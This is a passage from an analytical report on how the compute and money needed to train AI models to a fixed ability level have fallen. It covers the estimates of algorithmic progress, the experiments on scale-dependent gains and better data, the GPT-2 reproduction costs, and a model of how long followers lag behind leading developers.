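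|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | not comparable |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training of language models | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | Catch-up, mostly pre-training compute | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
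| Ho, 2026 | All training compute | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges in the last two rows are 80% intervals based on judgement, while the others are 95% intervals from statistical models.

Ho estimates a lower rate, two- to fivefold a year, from the scores of OpenAI models. One of them, the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

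### Objections to the software estimates

The lines rest on few models, and the results depend heavily on which ones Scher includes. When Scher used only the most reliable compute estimates, the line at 10 showed progress of just 1.15-fold a year, while the line at 45 still showed about 19,000-fold. A reader of the study argued that a method with such varied results is not reliable. Scher replied that the spread is a reason to doubt any exact number, but that most of the lines still fall faster than threefold a year. Removing Grok-3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the two models the reader suspected of driving the result, lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The reader accepted this and agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

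Errors in the compute estimates tend to make the fall in compute look too fast. The method always picks the model with the lowest compute, so a model with an underestimated compute figure is likely to set the record. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200-fold because of mistaken figures for models such as Aya Expanse 8B. Scher corrected these, but any smaller errors that remain would also inflate the rate.

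Newer models may also be better at benchmarks than at other work. Developers tune models to popular tests, and test questions leak into training data. The index also favours recent models because it includes tasks that use tools, which hardly anyone trained for in 2023. Ho thinks these effects should lower the estimates only slightly, since some of the gains carry over to other tasks.

Later results suggest that a model can match another's overall score and still be much worse at some things. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 on its medium setting, with both scoring 42 overall. Qwen beat GPT-5 on agent tasks by 55 to 46, but scored −42 against GPT-5's −10 on a test that rewards correct facts and penalises invented ones. Small models have less room to store facts, and more reasoning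 does not make up for this. The compute needed to match a model at everything therefore falls more slowly than the compute needed to match its average score. The difference may matter less for an agent that can look facts up.

Parker Whitfill raised a more technical objection to the statistical models. They usually assume that every developer has equally good software at a given date, but some have better algorithms and data than others. If the developers with the most compute also have the best software, the models attribute gains from software to compute, so k is too high and the estimate of software progress is too low. If developers with little compute have better software, the estimate is too high. Whitfill argued that progress could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's papers had estimated, and Ho called the objection potentially devastating.

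Ho answers that other kinds of evidence still point to a saving of several-fold a year. Fitting lines at fixed levels of ability does not assume that developers are equally efficient. But those lines follow the most efficient developer at each date, so a newcomer with average methods would need more compute than the lines imply.

The missing data on post-training could bias the estimates in either direction. Most published compute figures cover only pre-training. If a newer model owes part of its score to extensive RL, a study that counts the score but not the RL compute overstates the saving. Scher guessed that post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models, in which case the omission would make little difference. It could matter more for later models, since Grok 4 may have used as much compute for RL as for pre-training. The figures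 also leave out the compute used to train any larger model whose outputs the developer used.

On the other hand, studies of pre-training alone miss the savings from post-training. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks by as much as they would have with about ten times the training compute. Ho's tenfold guess is meant to allow for both problems, but developers publish too little about post-training for anyone to calculate a reliable trend.

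The evidence suggests that matching a given benchmark score probably takes less compute than it did a year earlier. A threefold reduction a year is a cautious figure for catch-up, and tenfold fits the best-supported line in Scher's data. Little evidence supports 60-fold as a general rate.

### A prediction for September 2026

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index, and Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. In the discussion of Scher's study, a reader who had criticised the method predicted that, by 29 September 2026, the lowest training compute of any model to reach a score of 65 would be about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 13 times less, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23, with a wider interval of 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24.

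Nobody can check this exactly as written, because Artificial Analysis has since replaced many of the index's tests. Design for Online's *DeepSeek*, which republishes Artificial Analysis' data, lists DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp at 32.9, apparently on the version introduced in early 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes yet another version, with nine evaluations, on which a score of 65 would mean something quite different.

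In direct comparisons, a much smaller model caught up well before the deadline. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has about 35 billion parameters but uses only three billion for each token. Artificial Analysis gave it 37 in April 2026, compared with DeepSeek's 32.9. Both models score 144 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* and *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*. The Qwen score is for the version that Alibaba has offered as an online service since February 2026, five months after DeepSeek's release.

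By the rule of six operations per parameter and token, the smaller model could have used as little as 3 × 10^23 FLOP only if it was trained on fewer than about 17 trillion tokens. The actual number is uncertain, but Alibaba trained the previous generation, Qwen3, on about 36 trillion. The same number would put Qwen3.5 35B-A3B at about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixfold saving. Even before adding post-training, this compute estimate is above both central predictions, though inside both intervals.

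Another candidate appeared shortly before the deadline. On 3 September 2026, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Horizon, a family of models with open training data and methods (MBZUAI, 2026). The seven-billion-parameter version scores 263 on a newer index in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*, about the same as Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, a later Alibaba model with the same design as the one that matched DeepSeek. K2 Horizon 7B would meet the reader's central prediction if its developers had trained it on no more than about seven trillion tokens.

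The data therefore do not show whether the compute fell 13-fold in the year. It probably fell several-fold, and the outcome probably lies within both 80% intervals. Either candidate may also have been trained on the outputs of larger models. The prediction allowed for this, but a developer working from scratch could not do it.

### The price of using a model

Some of the most quoted figures for falling AI costs are for using finished models. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found a 13-fold yearly fall across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science,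 cost about 30 cents a question with one of OpenAI's o3 models. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

An earlier Epoch AI study found that the price per token of models reaching a given score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score. Prices per token can mislead because newer models often use many more tokens to answer the same question. Gundlach et al. and Roodman and Bye avoided this problem by comparing the cost of running the whole test.

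The cost of using a model can fall while the cost of training one rises. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, scores the same as one with eight billion parameters trained on 15 trillion. The smaller model needs about a ninth as many operations for each token it produces, but training it takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 5.9 × 10^23 for the larger one. A company with many customers would pay more for training to save on every request. The two Qwen models in Scher's comparison show the opposite trade, where training is cheaper and use is more expensive.

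Prices also reflect competition. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches that score, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability before rivals catch up. A shrinking profit margin lowers the customer's bill without making the model cheaper to train or run. Companies may also sell below cost to win customers.

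When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, which many companies can offer in competition with one another, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the rate at which prices fell came down to about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives this as a halving time of about seven and a half months, compared with about eight months for the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues and about six for Amodei's guess. The figures support one another less than they seem to, because Gundlach and colleagues measured how efficiently finished models run, while Ho and colleagues measured how efficiently developers train them. Better designs can help with both, so falling prices make fast software progress more believable, but they don't show how fast training efficiency improves.

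### The combined rate

The yearly gains from hardware and software multiply. If chips improve by 49% a year and software improves threefold, the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of about 4.5 a year (1.49 × 3). If software improves tenfold, the factor is about 15.

A developer that had to keep renting H100s over the past year would have saved less:

| Software progress per year | With 49% better chips per dollar | With constant rents | With rents up 60% |
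|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.0-fold | 2-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 10-fold | 15-fold | 10-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 50-fold | 75-fold | 50-fold | 31-fold |

Even at the low end of Ho's range, better software would have more than offset the rise in rents. The right row for a given developer is much less certain than the right column. The tenfold rate assumes that the developer can use everything others have released, including models to learn from. A developer that trains from scratch should expect a lower rate, perhaps closer to threefold, because it can't use other developers' outputs.

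These rates apply to the compute for the final training run, which produces the model. A developer's whole budget would fall as fast only if experiments, salaries and practice tasks got cheaper at the same rate, and trend studies do not measure those costs. If final runs are a tenth of spending on research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, a 15-fold fall in their cost alone would cut that spending by only about 9%.

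## What drives the savings and whether small developers get them, from experiments

Trend studies show that the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls, but they don't show why, and the reason affects who benefits. If the savings come from small tricks that work at any size, a small developer can copy them from published papers. If they appear mainly in very large training runs, most of them go to the companies that can pay for such runs. If they come from better training data, they go to whoever can get the data. Researchers have tested these explanations by training models under controlled conditions.

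### Removing improvements one at a time

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies that training methods for language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced that gain. They measured each one by its compute-equivalent gain:

**compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs**

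A gain of 2 means that the new method needs half as much compute as the old one to reach the same error in predicting text.

In one experiment, researchers replaced parts of a small modern transformer with older versions. These parts included the method for marking word order and the optimiser's method for turning errors into new weights. Most of the newer parts gave a gain of less than 2x. All the improvements together, including the transformer design itself, gave a gain of 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap.

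For inventions that were hard to test this way, the team used published estimates: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. These multiply to just under 10-fold and bring the total to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold estimate is about 290 times that total.

### Savings that grow with the budget

All those tests used tiny models, and some inventions may save more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design before it, at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and learned from the same collection of web text. For both designs, the error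 followed the same kind of curve:

**reducible error = A × compute^(−α)**

Reducible error is the total error minus the part that no model could remove, which exists because text is never fully predictable. A and α are constants for each design. The team found an α of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute cuts the transformer's reducible error by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%.

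When reducible error is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales, each design follows a straight line that slopes downward. The horizontal distance between two lines represents the compute saved at the same error. An improvement that saves the same fraction at every budget shifts the line left without changing its slope. The transformer's line is steeper than the LSTM's, so the transformer saves a larger fraction of compute at larger budgets.

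Epoch AI gives a gain of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, based on the first version of the paper. The current version has 7.9 and 29 at about the same points. The gain grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute, according to the fitted lines.

A steeper line also makes a large compute budget more valuable. If one developer has 10,000 times as much compute as another, its reducible error is 46% lower when both use LSTMs and 58% lower when both use transformers. Both developers gain from switching to transformers, but the one with more compute gains more.

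Most of the other improvements didn't have this effect. The lines for a transformer with modern parts and one with parts from around 2017 were almost parallel, with α at 0.093 and 0.089.

The team found one other saving that grows with scale, by calculation instead of experiment. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model and relatively little on more data. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed with its Chinchilla model that the two should grow in equal proportion. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the two rules are within about 20% of each other at 10^20 FLOP. Small developers therefore wasted little compute by following the old advice, while developers with larger budgets wasted most of their compute.

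The team then extended its results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which it took as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain in 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| All the other improvements counted | 2.6 |
| **Total, multiplied together** | **about 3,360** |

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. At a budget of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a similar comparison in its 2026 review *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using the paper's earlier figures. The gain is 21,400-fold if budgets grow as they did historically, but 155-fold if they stay at 10^18 FLOP.

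The apparent rate of progress also depends on which older models researchers use for comparison. If developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers without inventing anything new, the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs seems to grow by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs increases with scale. Relative to ordinary transformers, the models remain twice as efficient at every size, so efficiency does not grow. Someone rebuilding a recent model, which is already a transformer, therefore gets no benefit from the 63% annual growth.

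### From tiny runs to large ones

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. The experiments don't justify that much confidence, because they stop at about 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI objects that the first version of the paper extrapolated their results across five orders of magnitude, to 10^23 FLOP.

Small errors in the slopes become large errors over such a distance. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the lines fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in every variation, so that finding is much better supported than the size of the gain.

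The lines imply a roughly 77-fold gain from the transformer at 2017 budgets, which is reasonably close to the 60-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had attributed to it from historical data. Nobody has trained an LSTM with a modern budget to check the longer extrapolation. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, and better settings could narrow the gap.

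The team may also have underestimated how much depends on scale. They counted mixture of experts as a constant 2x gain, but Forethought cites two studies that each found the gain grows with compute. Their estimates of its size differ, with one giving 7x at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20x at 10^20 FLOP.

The team also did not test data quality or post-training, which both matter a great deal for agents. Data quality went untested since every model learned from the same text. The team measured error in predicting text, but a model can get much better at useful tasks without predicting ordinary web pages any better.

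### Whether small teams can find the big improvements

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues at the University of Chicago had already divided inventions in a similar way in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They call an advance compute-dependent if it helps mainly in large runs and compute-independent if it helps about equally at any size. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, and they class both as compute-dependent. The compute-independent advances they reviewed had gains below 2.

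They then trained versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at two sizes. They added one technique at a time and measured how much compute it saved. A value below 1 means that the technique made training less efficient:

| Technique | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation (steadies the numbers inside the network) | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
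| Rotary embeddings (mark word order) | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (uses the chip's memory better) | Independent | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention (makes the finished model faster) | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks back at only some tokens) | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The results support the classification only weakly. Both compute-dependent techniques still did slightly more harm than good at the larger size. One of them, multi-query attention, is meant to make a finished model cheaper to run, so its effect on training is a poor measure of its value. The gain from the three "independent" techniques fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, which suggests that they may also depend on scale and help small models more. The two sizes are too close together to establish how either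 group of techniques depends on scale.

Josephson, who co-wrote this work, drew a stronger conclusion from it in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025). He argued that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain, and that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and confirm them.

The second claim is hard to reconcile with where those advances came from. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each one. By its estimates, the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which would cost about $90 at the worked example's rates. Researchers could have developed half of the 36 even if they had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s.

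Small teams can therefore invent methods that mostly benefit large ones. A method whose savings grow with scale may look good even in a small test, as the transformer did. Others may look useless or harmful until they are tried with more compute, so a small team would reject them. Josephson notes that a "small" experiment at a leading company can now use hundreds of H100s, enough to reveal effects that an academic group would miss. Barnett found that, among innovations that took significant resources, the amount needed has doubled each year.

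### The case for better data

On Scher's best-supported line, the compute needed to match GPT-4 has recently fallen 8.6-fold a year. GPT-4 was already a transformer, so most of this saving must have come from something other than the switch to transformers.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that the savings came mainly from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's much older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test-like questions. Microsoft's small Phi models also did well because of carefully chosen and synthetic text. Companies pay heavily for data, too. Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire people to write and label examples, each had revenue of about $1 billion.

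Millidge admits that this evidence is informal, and he suggested a direct test, training old and new designs on both old and new data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han ran such a test in September 2026 in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut it 3.7-fold.

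The two savings overlap. Patel and Han found that changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with the 44-fold they would have got by multiplying the separate gains. The result also depends on which tests are used. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than those trained on the older text used for GPT-2, probably because doing well on the tests depends on knowledge of ordinary English prose.

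Better filtering may also help small models most. A small model has little capacity to store its training text, so junk text harms it more. A very large model needs so much text that strict filtering can leave too little. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until using no filter was best. If this holds generally, the savings from filtering favour small budgets, unlike those from the transformer.

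Patel and Han's result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues, because an experiment can't detect gains from better data if it holds the data fixed, or savings that appear only in larger runs if it stops at 10^19 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks both explanations matter but doubts that they fully account for the numbers, partly because some studies that try to exclude synthetic data and distilled models still find very fast progress.

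Small developers gain more from some kinds of better data than from others. Anyone can use the public collections that Patel and Han tested. Expert-written examples cost money, and their owners keep them private. Synthetic text usually comes from a stronger model, which a developer working from scratch doesn't have.

### What it costs to rebuild GPT-2

Repeated reproductions of one old model, GPT-2, give the cleanest measure of falling training costs, because the target stays the same and the people who reproduce it publish their methods. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, calculates that training the model, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, cost OpenAI about $43,000, using 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week at $8 per chip-hour (quoted in Willison, 2026).

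Karpathy has since reproduced it several times, most recently with nanochat, a small open-source project for training a chatbot. For nanochat, the target is GPT-2's average score across 22 tests. The 2024 reproduction used a single test of common sense, so it is less comparable:

| Date | Time on eight H100s | Cost | Fall since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | (original hardware) | $43,000 | – |
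| 2024 | – | $672 | 64-fold |
| October 2025 | about 12 hours | $288 | 149-fold |
| January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 | about 600-fold |
| March 2026 | 1.65 hours | $40 | about 1,090-fold |

The 2024 cost comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, and the October 2025 time comes from Willison, in *nanochat*. Apidog's *train your own chatgpt* reports the 1.65-hour record, which RepoPilot dates to 14 March 2026. The last three costs assume $24 an hour for the eight chips.

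A 600-fold fall over seven years works out to about 2.5-fold a year (600^(1/7) ≈ 2.5). With the March record, the rate is about 2.7-fold a year. Karpathy expects further savings and thinks 2.5-fold is an underestimate.

Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses that the 600-fold saving is the product of a 6-fold gain from hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software tuned to the chips and 8-fold from better data. Gundlach puts the hardware gain at about tenfold by 2024, but uses an H100 speed twice the 16-bit figure in the worked example. With the lower speed, the gain is about 5.5-fold, close to Byrnes's 6-fold guess.

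Removing a sixfold hardware gain leaves a software saving of about 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. This rate is at the bottom of Ho's range of 2 to 50 and below the threefold rate that seemed cautious for catch-up. It applies to a developer that trains from random weights on public data.

A public contest isolates training methods even further, because contestants race to train a 124-million-parameter model to the same error on the same data, using eight H100s. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold speedup. By June the time had fallen to 77.34 seconds, according to a post by Yiping Wang listed on Backlist.

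That averages nearly sixfold progress a year, but most of it came early. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives a record time of about three minutes by January 2025. Since then, the record has improved by only about 1.8-fold a year. METR found that contestants got a 6.7-fold speed-up from ideas they imported directly from elsewhere, 3-fold from ideas they adapted and 1.6-fold from ideas they invented. Much of the early fall came from adding known methods to a simple starting program.

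Gundlach estimates that the compute needed at this scale, measured from 2019, fell about 1.6-fold a year with the data held fixed, or roughly 2.2-fold including better data and better use of it. The lower figure almost equals the 1.58-fold a year that the *Origin* experiments imply for 10^18 FLOP. Gundlach acknowledges that the match is partly luck. For 2019 to 2023, the years both methods cover, the contest implies a total gain of 6.8-fold and the experiments only 2.9-fold.

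### Why a small model may mislead

Training costs may fall more slowly for larger models than they did for GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-2 before anyone knew how to divide compute well between model size and data, and probably trained it on the same text many times. Later developers saved by avoiding these mistakes, but that saving can't be repeated. The contest also rewards tricks that suit one model on one set of chips. Keller Jordan, who founded it, has said that some of these tricks are unlikely to work on larger models, and Gundlach found slightly larger gains in smaller models.

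The estimate could also be too low. Savings that grow with scale hardly appear in a model this small, and contestants may discard methods that would help a larger one. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a student team that tried a couple of dozen changes to save 0.6 seconds. Several newer optimisers failed because they need more than 1,500 steps to warm up, which is longer than the whole run. Some ideas do carry over, though. Muon, an optimiser introduced in the contest, later helped train the much larger GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

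The published cost of a record also excludes the cost of finding it. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that spent two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps. They made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 H200-hours to cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. At $2 an hour, that is about $28,000 for a 2% reduction in steps. Other developers can copy the result for free because it is public, but they couldn't if a company had kept it secret.

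### How small is small

In these experiments, "small" means budgets far below those of any developer discussed so far. SmolLM3 cost under $1 million to pre-train, yet it used about 200,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in the *Origin* experiments, and 15 times the 2023 compute budget at which Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at 3,360. A developer with that much compute already gets most of the benefit of the transformer and of Chinchilla's rule. With less than a tenth of Llama 3's compute, DeepSeek-V3 also relied on mixture of experts, a method that seems to work best at scale.

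Developers with a few million dollars can therefore still get the savings already made, despite scale dependence. But scale dependence limits what they gain from methods that become worthwhile only at budgets above theirs, and it gives the leaders a bigger advantage from their larger budgets than they would have if the line were flatter.

There is less evidence for agents. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works better at scale, because weak models succeed too rarely to learn much, though a stronger small model can succeed often enough. Gundlach and colleagues measured how the savings in pre-training change with compute, but nobody has yet done the same for reinforcement learning.

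## A formal model of why leaders can stay ahead while costs fall

Both small and large developers can copy most published savings. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models what happens when everyone gets the same savings. In its model, more and more developers can afford any given ability, but the biggest spenders stay ahead.

### From money to performance

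The model has two steps. Money buys operations, and operations produce performance:

**operations = f_h(money)**

**performance = f_a(operations)**

The function f_h describes how much computing a dollar buys, and f_a describes how well the developer's algorithms use it. Together they give performance as a function of money:

**performance = f_a(f_h(money)) = f_c(money)**

Pilz and colleagues call f_c "compute efficiency". Performance here means something a developer can measure directly, such as a language model's error in predicting text. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as fixing a bug, and it may appear suddenly while performance improves smoothly.

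Chips and algorithms both improve, so next year's f_c gives more performance than this year's at every budget, which is the performance effect. If performance also rises continuously with money, the same performance that a given budget buys today will cost less next year, which is the access effect. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

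When efficiency improves, the whole curve of performance against spending shifts. A developer with a fixed budget gets better performance, and a developer aiming for a fixed level of performance spends less. An improvement that helps newcomers therefore usually helps the leaders too.

The idea comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which examines what would happen if AI systems could learn from less data. Tucker and colleagues found that the companies with the most data would also get better systems and might have more to gain from them, so the common expectation that improved data efficiency would weaken those companies was only partly correct.

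### How long a follower waits

The curves in the paper have no numbers on them, but a simple formula shows how the model behaves:

**performance = log₁₀(money × efficiency)**

Suppose efficiency starts at 1 and grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess for software alone. A leader spends $1 billion on each year's model, and a follower spends $10 million.

| Year | Leader, constant $1 billion | Follower, constant $10 million | Leader, spending up 3.5-fold a year |
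|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 9 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 13.6 |
| 4 | 13 | 11 | 15.2 |

The follower reaches the leader's starting level of 9 after two years, but by then the leader is at 11. The gap stays at two points for as long as both budgets stay the same. The wait depends only on how far apart the budgets are and how fast efficiency grows:

**lag in years = log(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ log(yearly growth in efficiency)**

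Frontier developers have increased their budgets over time. If the leader's spending grows 3.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for frontier training costs, the leader gains about 1.54 points a year while the follower gains one. The follower still reaches every level eventually, but its lag grows by about half a year every year. It reaches the leader's year 1 level 2.5 years after the leader does, and the leader's year 3 level 3.6 years after.

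A follower could stop the lag from growing by raising its own spending just as fast. It would then trail by a constant 1.3 years, but its model in year 3 would cost $429 million.

The result also depends on the rate of efficiency growth, which researchers do not know well:

| Growth in efficiency per year | Lag with constant budgets | Yearly increase in the lag if only the leader's spending grows 3.5-fold |
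|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 4.5-fold | 3.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 15-fold | 1.7 years | 0.5 years |

Fast progress therefore helps a follower in one respect, because it shortens the wait for any given level.

The lag is the same for any curve on which performance depends only on money multiplied by efficiency, because the follower matches the leader's earlier performance when its product reaches the same value. The performance gap, however, depends on the curve. Gundlach and colleagues found that a transformer's reducible error falls by 19% with each tenfold increase in compute, so a leader with 100 times the follower's compute always has about 35% less reducible error. But both errors shrink as efficiency grows. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the absolute difference between them falls to about a third of its initial value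 after five years.

Whether a shrinking difference matters depends on what the models can do. Pilz and colleagues imagine a capability that appears once performance passes a threshold. In the example with constant budgets and a threshold of 10, the leader has the capability after one year, the follower after three, and an individual with $10,000 after six. The leader has no competition from the follower for two years, even though both improve at the same rate.

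### What changes the result

A ceiling on useful performance lets followers catch up. Pilz and colleagues cite programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now improves them very little. If performance in the example could not go above 12, the leader would reach the ceiling in year 3 and the follower would catch up in year 5. A ceiling can also be practical. For example, a voice-controlled device that needs only a few commands does not benefit from recognising rare words.

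For agents, though, a small difference in performance near a ceiling can matter a lot. Raising an agent's reliability on each step from 99% to 99.9% raises its chance of finishing a 100-step task without a mistake from about 37% to about 90%. Tucker and colleagues make a similar point about systems whose output feeds into other systems, where the last bit of accuracy may make the combination usable.

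Markets can also reward the leader out of proportion to its advantage in performance. If all customers choose the best model, its developer wins them all, however small its lead. Tucker and colleagues conclude that better efficiency has no effect in such a market, because it leaves the developers' ranking unchanged. Pilz and colleagues add that a leader may keep its customers even after rivals have matched its model, for instance by building the model into software that people already use. In trading and lawsuits, a slightly better model may also be enough to beat an opponent. Smaller developers may do better by specialising, and Pilz and colleagues point to finance and coding models that beat GPT-4 in their own fields.

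The model assumes that everyone has the same methods, but companies keep many of theirs secret. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. With constant budgets, the follower's lag in the example grows from two years to three if it learns of every improvement a year late. Some large developers also design their own chips, which they can use earlier and probably more cheaply than outsiders.

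Developers' secrets do get out. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months. But the leader can copy the follower too, especially if the follower publishes its work, so copying narrows the gap only if the follower gains more from it than the leader does. Even a developer that learned everything about a new model on the day of its release would need months to train its own.

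Distillation favours the follower. Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. In the example, a fivefold compute saving for the follower alone would cut its lag from two years to 1.3. The follower would still be behind, and a leader can limit distillation by restricting access to its best models.

Scarce data could either shrink the leader's advantage or protect it. More compute improves a model only if there is enough data to train on. If all developers ran short of the same public text, extra spending would improve the leader's model less, much as it does near a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues cited a forecast that high-quality text could run out by 2026, but developers have since supplemented human-written text with large amounts of synthetic text. If one company owned data that nobody else could get, a follower might never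 match it, however cheap computing became.

Tucker and colleagues considered two forms of efficiency gain. One multiplies what each developer has by the same factor, as a better algorithm does, which leaves the ratio between developers unchanged. The other adds the same amount to everyone, as a shared source of data might, which narrows the ratio.

Released weights are closer to the additive kind. Suppose somebody releases a model that cost $100 million to train, and further training adds to that investment. A follower with $10 million then has the equivalent of $110 million, and a leader with $1 billion has the equivalent of $1.1 billion, so the ratio falls from 100 to 10 and the lag from two years to one. Real models do not combine this neatly, and the leader may have little use for a model weaker than its own, in which case the gap narrows further. A developer building from scratch can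 use neither released weights nor distillation.

### Why cheaper training can raise spending

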